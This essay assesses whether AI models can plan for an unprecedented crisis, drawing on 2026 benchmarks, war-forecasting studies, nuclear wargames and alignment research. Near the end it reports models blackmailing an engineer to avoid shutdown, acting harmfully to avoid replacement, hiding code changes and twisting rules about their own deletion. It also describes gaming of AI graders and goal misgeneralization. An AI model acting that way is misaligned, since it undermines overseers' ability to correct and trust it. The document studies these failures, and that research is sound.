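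Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's version the night it was released. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist married to Moshkovitz, quotes her comment that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". He also lists a faster way to multiply matrices that uses a completely different approach from earlier records. Another result answers a question that he and a colleague posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

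In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. It states that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, has no short formula of a particular kind. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the two proofs establish different minimum lengths for the formula, so one was probably not copied from the other.

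### What the proofs settle

The proofs show that AI systems can reach new results. No training data could have contained these proofs, and specialists had searched for them for so long that a slight variation on a known proof would probably not have worked. The absence of an example from a model's training data is therefore no longer enough reason to conclude that the model will fail in a crisis.

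It is less clear whether the systems succeeded by combining known parts. A completely new code would be a new part, which is more than the proposal requires. But Moshkovitz was giving a first impression, and Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs so far. Mathematicians may still find familiar ideas in the construction.

The list of successes also leaves out how many problems the systems tried and failed to solve. A ministry cannot choose which problems it faces, so it needs to know how often a model succeeds on problems that were not hand-picked.

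A mathematician knows all the rules for getting from one step of a proof to the next, but a ministry responding to a crisis may have to discover the rules as it goes.

The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer to this because it consists of games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 percent, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (凤凰网, 2026). On the 25 public games, it used 64.1 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. This is good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly when it can act and see what happens. In the invented case, though, the ministry would have to wait days to see the effect of opening a relief centre, and people might die if it was a mistake.

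### Checking and retrying

Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that no AI result with a Lean certificate had been withdrawn, while several without one had. AI systems therefore produce some wrong proofs, and the checker is very good at rejecting them.

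A checker also makes repeated attempts useful. If a system has a 1 percent chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, 500 attempts will produce at least one correct proof 99.3 percent of the time, and the checker will identify it. A model with a 1 percent chance of writing a sound crisis plan could also write 500 plans, but the ministry would have to choose one without a checker.

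The ministry can carry out only one plan. It may not know for weeks whether the plan worked, and it will never see what another plan would have done. Officials may also disagree about what counts as success. For example, the envoys might be able to reopen a port this week by letting one of the armies control it for ten years. The hospitals would get their diesel, but no calculation can establish whether the deal is worth making.

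### Research without a score

Scientific research poses some of the same difficulties, because researchers have to choose a question before anyone can measure the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks.

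*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, each wrote a research paper. Researchers who had written two existing papers reviewed the agents' versions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent's paper got 2 and the other got 1. The reviewers found no new contribution, and one objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were judging work close to their own.

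*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a larger trial in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Almost all of the 135 papers scored zero by the strictest standard, partly because 128 lacked required files or records, such as a plan written before the tests. A more informative measure is whether a paper passed every check on its honesty and soundness. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, while six of the other agents had no papers that did.

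Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem and a way to score it. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments on eight such problems in AI research. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computing for its experiments, though the margin of error was wide. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

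Choosing a research question is similar to a ministry's choice between plans. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this kind of judgement by asking models which proposal experienced researchers had preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. As Anthropic explains, a poor choice of direction can waste a lot of time, but the only standard for judging the choice is human opinion. Other researchers agreed with the first ratings only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the raters had discussed their scores and the team had removed those given with little confidence.

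A model's score on such a test is hard to interpret. People disagreed about almost a third of the choices even after discussion, and with only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that one of the models, Claude Fable, had little room to think and could not search the web.

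Weak judgement quickly cancels the benefit of having many plans. Suppose a model writes 64 plans, only one of which is sound, and a judge compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The sound plan has to win six rounds. A judge who is right in 68 percent of comparisons, the rate at which the safety researchers agreed after discussion, will pick the sound plan about 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for a random choice. A judge who is right in 90 percent of comparisons will pick it 53 percent of the time, and a perfect judge will always pick it.

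The errors may also tend towards optimism. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals and found that the models generally overrated them. A ministry that asks a model whether its plan will work should therefore expect too many favourable answers. It would do better to ask how the plan is most likely to fail, and have a specialist judge how serious that is.

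### Parts of a response that a program can check

A supporter of the proposal can reply that a crisis response also contains many problems with checkable answers. Routing lorries and controlling stocks are the clearest examples. A hospital's diesel tomorrow is its diesel today, plus deliveries, minus use. If a hospital has 40,000 litres, burns 5,000 a day and expects its next delivery in ten days, it will run out two days before the delivery. A program can find this error immediately and return the schedule to the model, which can revise it as often as necessary.

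The reply is right, and it covers much of the work. The parts of the ministry's plan differ in how soon they can be checked and what they can be checked against.

| Part of the plan | Possible check | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry routes | Compare with road maps, load limits and driving hours | Before the lorries leave |
| Diesel schedule | Calculate every hospital's stock for each of the thirty days | Before the first delivery |
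| Epidemic forecast | Compare with new case counts | After days or weeks |
| Choice of port | See how the talks go, but only for the port chosen | After weeks |
| Deaths to risk in order to keep homes heated | None, because officials have to decide | Never |

The checks at the top of the table are only as reliable as the facts they use. A program will approve a route over a bridge that collapsed yesterday if nobody has updated the map. It will also approve a diesel schedule based on normal use when the epidemic has doubled consumption.

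A checkable goal can also be the wrong goal. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving AI systems tasks with an easily verified number to improve, but says people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. The advice is about safety research, but it applies equally to allocating diesel. If the only requirement is that no hospital runs out, a model can meet it by closing the two smallest hospitals and sending their fuel elsewhere. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar tendency in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems and is very good at doing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but has trouble working out what the user wanted. The ministry therefore has to write down what a schedule must not do, such as leave a district without a hospital, and have the program check that as well.

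Officials can also change a decision to make it easier to check. Before the ministry relies on the western port for all its diesel, it can ask for safe passage for one small tanker. Before it opens 200 relief centres, it can open five and compare infections among visitors with those in nearby districts a week or two later. Such trials take time that a hospital with ten days of diesel may not have, so the ministry should first test the decisions that would be hardest to reverse.

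## Tests on disaster-response planning and on a war that began after training

Several tests published in 2026 are closer to a health ministry's thirty-day plan than proofs and research papers are. In one, models plan with real disaster-response software, and in others they forecast an actual war or lead a country through an invented one.

### Planning with 26 disaster tools

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterBench*, tested whether models can combine specialised programs into a working plan. They collected 26 programs, including tools that find landslides in satellite images, count a crowd in bad weather or predict flood depth. The models received a request in everyday language and a description of what each tool does, needs and produces. They had to list the right tools in order and state which files or earlier results each step would use.

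Many of the tools sound alike. One detects objects in fog and another in low light, and one looks for anomalies in forests and another in cities. The researchers defined 81 permitted links between tools and their data but did not show them to the models, which had to infer from the descriptions which parts fit together.

The 233 tasks needed between one and nine steps each, with an average of about 2.5. A plan counted as correct only if every step had the right tool, inputs, outputs and references to earlier steps. The researchers tested 14 models, each with five prompting methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 73 percent of plans correct. GPT-5.4 reached 66 percent, slightly less than the best results of two open models, and the smallest model never passed 37 percent. These tests mostly date from April 2026, and developers have since released stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the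 percentages probably understate what a ministry could achieve now.

Accuracy fell sharply once a plan needed more than two steps. Gemini was almost perfect on one-step tasks but got 53 to 61 percent of four-step plans right, depending on the prompting method. If it had got each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would have completed 81 percent of four-step plans. The lower actual score suggests that combining the steps was itself difficult, although the longer tasks may also have used harder tools.

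### Finding the first error

An early mistake in a plan can spoil every later step, so Chen and colleagues wrote a program that finds the first mistake. It compares a failed plan with the correct one step by step, checking the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the references to earlier steps, and stops at the first difference. It compares the plans' lengths only if all the steps they share match.

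Here is an invented failure that uses the benchmark's flood tools. Officials have recent rainfall data and want to know how fast traffic will move through a district that is about to flood. The correct plan has four steps:

1. Forecast the rainfall.
2. Convert the forecast into a form the flood tool accepts.
3. Predict the depth of the water.
4. Estimate traffic speed from the depth.

A model lists all four tools in the right order, but in step 3 it gives the flood tool the original forecast instead of the converted one. The program finds no difference in the first two steps. In step 3 it finds the right tool with the wrong input, so it records an input error and ignores step 4, whose result would be wrong anyway. An official who read only the tool names would think the plan was correct. A thirty-day plan can fail in the same way if its diesel schedule uses last month's patient numbers instead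 of the new epidemic forecast.

The program's labels can be misleading. If the model had left out the conversion, the flood tool would have appeared in step 2, so the program would have recorded a wrong tool rather than a missing step. The program labeled 49 percent of the 8,523 failures as beginning with a wrong tool and 36 percent as beginning with wrong inputs, outputs or references. It labeled most of the rest as plans with unnecessary extra steps.

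Writing out the reasoning first raised the average score from 45 to 51 percent, and reasoning about one tool at a time raised it to 54 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that written steps help, but worked examples may also have contributed to the gains. The prompt for immediate answers contained none, while the other two contained two and four. One of the four examples was a flood plan with the first three steps above, so for some tasks the models had just seen most of the combination they needed.

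Written reasoning can also lower scores. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 58 to 36 percent when it had to reason first, because the reasoning interfered with the strict output format. When software enforced the format, the model scored 62 percent. Testers should therefore check whether a low score comes from bad planning or bad formatting.

Nobody ran the plans. Experts checked that each task had one correct plan, but a workable alternative they overlooked would still count as a failure. Most of the tasks are simple chains, so they hardly test merging and do not test feedback at all.

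### Forecasting a war from the news

A real crisis contains interactions that no test designer chose. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on a war that began after the models' training cutoffs, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, including the first strikes, a halt in Qatar's gas production and the appointment of a new supreme leader in Iran. For each moment, they gave the models news articles dated before it. The number of available articles rose from 158 at the first moment to 1,787 at the last, when the oldest no longer fit in the prompt. The models then answered 42 questions with checkable outcomes, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and gave a probability for each.

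A model that gave an event an 80 percent chance scored 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it did not. The average score was 0.72.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and first retaliation | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries and targets | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about politics among many actors. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that insurers could in effect close the strait by cancelling their cover for ships, even if Iran never physically blocked it. The models did worst on a political question, whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to build nuclear weapons. They gave this an average probability of 82 percent, but it did not happen in the period the researchers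 checked.

But the economic questions may have been easier. One was whether gas prices were likely to rise significantly after Qatar, a major exporter, had stopped production. There were only nine economic questions and seven about political signals, so a few easy ones could account for much of the gap.

### The precedent of June 2025 and the talks in Geneva

The obvious precedent for the war was the 12-day war of June 2025, in which Israel and the United States bombed Iran. Iran's response to the American strikes was weak, and it gave advance warning. Anyone who relied on that case would have expected another short exchange.

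At the time of the first strikes, several models rejected the precedent and correctly predicted a larger war. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that Iran's leaders were less afraid of total war because they had already survived one American attack. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also concluded that the old caution had gone.

This looks like the ability the proposal needs, since the models identified a changed condition that made an old case a bad guide. But they may have taken the argument from news coverage. In one answer, Claude cites a published analysis for the idea that the earlier war had freed Iran from its fear of total war. Picking the right analysis out of hundreds of conflicting articles is useful, but a ministry facing a truly new crisis may have no such analysis to draw on.

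Other models misinterpreted the diplomacy. The day before the attack, American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva, and Omani mediators reported significant progress. The United States had meanwhile assembled a huge force in the region. The researchers asked the models whether the United States was likely to strike Iran and, separately, whether it could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action.

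| Model | Probability of strikes | Probability of putting sanctions or diplomacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 75% | 65% |

GPT-5.4 treated the force as a bargaining tool. Claude's reasoning was that the president could no longer withdraw the force without losing credibility, so it gave the talks less weight.

GPT-5.4's answers to the two questions add up to 135 percent and are hard to reconcile, even though the questions are not exact opposites. The models answered each question in a separate request, so nothing kept their answers consistent. A ministry could get similar contradictions if it asks about the port talks in one request and the fuel schedule in another. It can catch them by asking for the probabilities of all possible outcomes at once and checking that they add up to 100 percent.

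### How far to trust the scores

Li and colleagues recorded an event as not having happened if it had not occurred by the time they wrote the paper in March, at least a week after the moment in question. Some forecasts they scored as wrong may therefore only have been early. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' arguments.

The scoring rule also rewards overconfidence. Suppose a model estimates that an event has a 70 percent chance. By that estimate, reporting 70 percent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 100 percent has an expected score of 0.70. Scoring the square of the error would remove this incentive. A forecaster who answered 100 percent to every question would score the share of events that happened, and many of the questions were about whether a growing war would grow further. Li and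 colleagues compare the models with one another but not with a simple rule of this kind, so it is hard to judge how good 0.72 is.

The study also covers only one war, and the researchers asked each model each question once. Some questions overlap, such as two about airspace closures on the same day. The 42 questions therefore provide much less evidence than 42 unrelated ones would.

Some news from after the question dates seems to have been included in the prompts. One question for 28 February was whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's answer mentions that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases, and it names the new supreme leader, whose appointment the researchers date to 3 March. News sites often update an article without changing its original date, which may be how this happened. Claude gave retaliation a probability of 95 percent, the highest of the five models, but its prompt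 apparently already contained the result.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes one safeguard, a search tool that rejects any page containing a date after the cutoff. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to estimate on 11 June 2026 the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The tool blocked a page that mentioned 18 June. Claude estimated 35 percent and human forecasters 11 percent, and no meeting took place. The safeguard works only if the page prints the later date, so copies of pages saved before the cutoff are safer.

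### How new the war was

The models' training data did not include the war, but it did include similar events. Iran had fought the same two opponents eight months earlier, and attacks on tankers in the Gulf go back to the 1980s. Economists have studied oil supply disruptions since at least the 1970s. The models did best on the economic questions, and the training data probably contained the most related material for those. Direct coverage of those topics could explain the result just as well as compositional generalization could.

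Other parts of the war were less familiar, such as the killing of a supreme leader in the first strikes and the spread of the war to nine countries within days. Scores were lowest, at 0.55, for the moment when the ninth country had joined and Israel had invaded Lebanon. But predicting who will join a war is hard even with many precedents, so low scores on those questions don't prove that the models lacked a precedent.

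One way to tell the difference is to answer every question as if June 2025 were repeating. This rule would predict a weak Iranian response and an end to the fighting within about two weeks. Where the rule gives the right answer, a model could have succeeded by copying, so the informative questions are those where the rule fails.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can avoid both leaked news and real precedents by inventing the crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent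 could not tell it was an accident.

Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once, though accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's choices to that level. Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

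The games also test forecasting, and the worst mistakes came from an interaction between losing and time pressure: GPT-5.2 reacted to losing differently when time was running out. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight.

GPT-5.2's opponents did not foresee how a deadline would change its behavior. In one game, it spent 18 turns mostly doing less than it threatened. Gemini learned this pattern correctly and forecast a large conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. Payne found that the models in these games often identified the warning signs but still predicted restraint. A ministry should therefore ask a model how each risk it lists changed its forecast, because the model may have ignored that risk.

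The evidence on deadlines is only suggestive, because Payne built the deadlines into certain scenarios, and those games also differed in other ways. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the effect.

Small changes of wording can matter just as much. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a fictional conflict where a nuclear strike would guarantee victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Bad translation probably doesn't explain the gap, because in a version where Claude's side was already winning, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English, with the rest of the prompt still in English, cut launches from 93 to 37 percent. Five of the other models launched in most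 runs whatever the language.

A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models about 151 scenarios written by experts, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. They asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time. On questions about how far to escalate a conflict, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. A model can be fairly consistent and still produce that rate, because an option it picks 85 percent of the time will come up in all five runs only 44 percent of the time. Still, a single answer, which is all that Li and colleagues collected for each question about the war, may not be the one the model usually gives.

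Simulations have no real outcome to check against, and Jensen and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers. Comparing the models with people partly makes up for this. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a game about Greenland with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This can show whether a model behaves unusually, but not whether the usual behaviour would work in a new crisis.

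### A test on a crisis the model has not seen

A ministry, or an outside tester working for it, can combine the useful features of these studies:

1. Choose a crisis that began after the model's training cutoff, or invent one. Use saved copies of documents, and turn off the model's access to the web.
2. Have specialists write down the correct answers, with an acceptable range for each number, before the model sees anything.
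3. Test each part alone, then the parts in pairs, then the whole crisis. Repeat every test several times and vary the wording.
4. Work out what the scores on the parts predict for the pairs and the whole, and compare this with the actual scores.
5. Check whether the plan from the most similar old crisis would have given the right answer.

Starting with a real crisis makes sense because officials can compare the model's answers with what happened. Li, Das and Shirado (2025) give similar advice in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, after working with a university's emergency team for more than a year. They simulated an emergency at a graduation ceremony with up to 13,000 simulated people. The team trusted the simulation only after checking parts of it against reality, and then used it to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, not to predict what would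 happen.

The figures in this example are invented. A tester writes 20 versions of the port crisis, with different numbers and circumstances, and runs each version ten times. The three parts are forecasting the number of patients, scheduling diesel for the hospitals, and deciding what the envoys should offer for a port. To succeed at a joint task, the model has to make the right decision and get the supporting figures within the agreed ranges. If only the decision counted, a model choosing between two ports would be right half the time by guessing.

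| Task | Score expected if combining adds no difficulty | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic forecast | – | 90% |
| Diesel schedule | – | 95% |
| Port talks | – | 80% |
| Forecast and diesel | 85–90% | 86% |
| Forecast and talks | 70–80% | 71% |
| Diesel and talks | 75–80% | 52% |
| All three | 65–80% | 47% |

The expected scores are ranges because the tester doesn't know how often the model's errors on different parts coincide. For diesel and talks, the score should be 80 percent if the model fails on diesel only in runs where it also fails on the talks, and 75 percent if it never fails on both in the same run.

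The actual score of 52 percent for diesel and talks together is far below that range. With 200 attempts, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points, or somewhat more because runs of the same version tend to have similar results. The other two pairs are within their ranges, so the model's difficulty is in combining diesel and talks. This also explains its score for the whole crisis. If it succeeds at diesel and talks together 52 percent of the time and at the forecast 90 percent of the time, it should succeed at all three about 0.52 × 0.90 = 47 percent of the time, which matches its actual score.

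The tester now looks for the first error in each failed plan. In a typical plan, the western port can supply 120,000 litres of diesel a day and the hospitals need 100,000. The army that controls the port demands 30,000 litres a day in exchange for letting ships in. When the model handles only the negotiations, it reasonably accepts, because the alternative is no port. When it handles only the schedule, it correctly finds that 120,000 litres are enough. In the joint task, it accepts the army's demand but leaves the schedule unchanged, so the hospitals will get 90,000 litres a day, 10,000 less than they need.

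The ministry might fix this by telling the model to recalculate the schedule after every concession. The tester should then try the instruction on new versions of the crisis, because the model may have learned only to check for this army and this port.

Before the test, the specialists judged that the plan from the most similar past crisis would work unchanged in eight of the 20 versions. The model succeeded in 56 of its 80 attempts at those versions, or 70 percent, and in 38 of its 120 attempts at the other 12, or 32 percent. If it did equally well on the separate parts in both groups, the difference suggests that much of its success came from crises that behave like past ones, much as composition equivalence inflated the small models' scores on strings of letters. For a crisis unlike any on record, 32 percent is a better estimate of the model's success rate than the overall figure of 47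 percent.

Twenty versions of one crisis test a model on only one kind of crisis, and it may do better or worse on others. Testing several kinds helps, but the uncertainty shrinks slowly. A model that succeeds in eight of ten unrelated crises could have a true success rate anywhere between about 44 and 97 percent.

The ministry in the invented case can also test the model on its own crisis, which no outsider could have prepared as a test. The virus appeared two months ago, so if the model's training cutoff is earlier than that, the crisis is new to it. Officials can give the model the reports from the first month, ask for a plan and forecasts for the second, and compare its answers with what happened. The test uses records they already have and covers the ministry's own hospitals, ports and armies. It will miss any interaction that has not yet appeared, such as the effects of running out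 of diesel.

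## Whether safe conduct carries over to a new crisis along with skill

Testing a model on the ministry's crisis shows how often its forecasts and plans are right. The ministry also needs to know what goals the model will pursue once it has some control over fuel, money or messages. A model can combine everything it has learned and still use the result to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in ordinary conditions.

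Suppose a developer trains a model to schedule diesel deliveries in a simulator and rewards it when every hospital stays supplied. In the simulator, hospitals that need fuel always phone to ask. The model may learn either to keep hospitals supplied or to clear the list of requests, since both earn the same reward. In the invented case, some hospitals have lost both phone service and power. A model that learned to clear requests will send them nothing, even if it plans perfect routes and can correctly tell an official which hospitals have probably lost power.

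### One reward that fits two goals

In *goal misgeneralization*, a model stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations. They are old for the field and used small networks that played video games, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses one of them to explain the idea.

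In that game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network still went skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct, but getting the coin and going to the end had always earned it equally during training.

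Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A later replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them wherever they were placed. So a few examples may be enough to fix the problem, but somebody has to realise which two goals need separating. The developer of the diesel model could include a few hospitals with dead phones, but would first have to think of that possibility.

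### What later work adds for language models

A model may act consistently even in an unfamiliar situation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small networks to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross, then offered each network 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects a network would favour in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for checking. The networks therefore had consistent preferences, which nobody had trained into them directly. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so later training may not erase an earlier aim.

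Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a similar failure in language models. They taught a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused questions labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The rewards had trained the model to answer as Alice, so it refused B questions even though it still had the knowledge to answer them.

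In another version the labels were years. A model trained on tasks from 2025 performed poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. This is worrying for a ministry because a new crisis always comes after the training data. But the researchers built these failures on purpose, so the experiments show that such failures can happen, not that they are common.

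Claude 4, like commercial models from other companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's behavior largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations, and its good conduct there did not reliably carry over to tasks in which it used tools on its own. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced the misconduct, even though the tools were not useful for the requests. The problem persists, however, and Anthropic describes later simulations in which agents altered records and hid a change to computer code.

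### Fixed rules, or reasons for judging new cases

A developer cannot train a model on every situation, so it has to decide what should guide the model in situations that training didn't cover. It can give the model fixed rules, or explain the purposes behind them and let the model judge new cases. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles for its Claude models with a constitution meant to explain why the company wants each kind of behaviour.

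The diesel schedule shows the appeal of teaching a model the reasons behind its rules. A rule that fuel goes only to hospitals that have filed a request prevents theft in normal times, but in a blackout it cuts off the hospitals in greatest need. A model that knows the rule's purpose can ask the ministry for an exception and suggest sending an inspector with the lorry to prevent theft.

Anthropic also makes a good case for rules in its constitution. Clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. Anthropic thinks they make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be robust, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. It still generally favours judgement, and tries to explain the rules it keeps.

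All three of those conditions hold in the port talks. An army could tell the model that children will die tonight unless it promises 30,000 litres of hospital diesel, and the model would have no way to check. If the model may never promise fuel without the health minister's approval, the army can't use this story to get the promise from it. An unprecedented crisis strengthens the case against fixed rules, because old rules fit it worst, but also the case for them, because nobody has seen how well the model judges in such a crisis.

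### Experiments on training with reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A *model spec* is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. Their method adds a stage of training on invented documents that discuss the spec, before the model is trained on examples of good behaviour.

In the first experiment, two copies of a Llama model were trained on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One copy had earlier been trained on documents that attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were consistent with either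 preference, much as the reward in CoinRun was consistent with two goals, and the documents determined which preference each copy learned.

The researchers then put models in charge of a company's email, which showed that the models might be replaced and gave them a chance to prevent it by doing harm. Combining the documents with examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Without the documents, examples that included written reasoning lowered the rates to 48 and 14 percent, respectively.

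To compare rules with reasons, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with explanations. Both additions improved conduct and made models less likely to twist their own rules to justify harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of a model that treated its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. One model twisted its rules in this way 20 percent of the time when given only the rules, 12 percent with subrules, and 2 percent with explanations.

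Giving reasons worked better on this measure, but more detailed rules also helped. According to The Decoder, concrete guidance worked better than general advice such as behaving like an ethical human. The comparison covers only one type of misconduct, and the researchers did not check whether the benefits persist after reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test lowered misconduct only slightly, from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, misconduct fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of these examples, with 85 million *tokens* (words or parts of words), lowered it to about 1 percent. Conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma had the same effect with only 3 million tokens. Because these conversations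 are quite unlike the test, they are better evidence that conduct can carry over to a new situation.

OpenAI's results are less encouraging. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), its researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well, and another on documents about AIs that behaved badly. The copies differed on questions close to those stories, but on tests where they acted as agents, both did about as well on average as a copy trained on neither set. This may be partly because OpenAI deliberately left out any later safety training, since Li and colleagues also found that documents alone achieved much less than documents followed by examples. But Kutasov and colleagues found that gains from documents and stories lasted through later reinforcement learning. The results therefore conflict somewhat, and the documents and models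 differed too much to say why.

A ministry usually cannot retrain a model, but it can write its own principles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason about whatever principles they receive. On principles that were not in their training, five such models gave answers that won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons with answers from models that only had the principles in their instructions. The comparisons covered only answers, and a model that writes well about a principle may not follow it when it controls a fuel depot.

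On this evidence, the ministry should set a few firm rules for actions it could not undo, explain the purpose of each rule, and let the model use its judgement in all other cases.

### Well-behaved agents in a team

Good conduct in one agent may not be enough if the ministry uses several. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

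In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for two other models, and five points or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A ministry therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or even from how the same team behaved on another job.

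Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to *diffusion of responsibility*, the psychologists' term for when bystanders each leave an emergency to somebody else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap in that task, but less in the news task.

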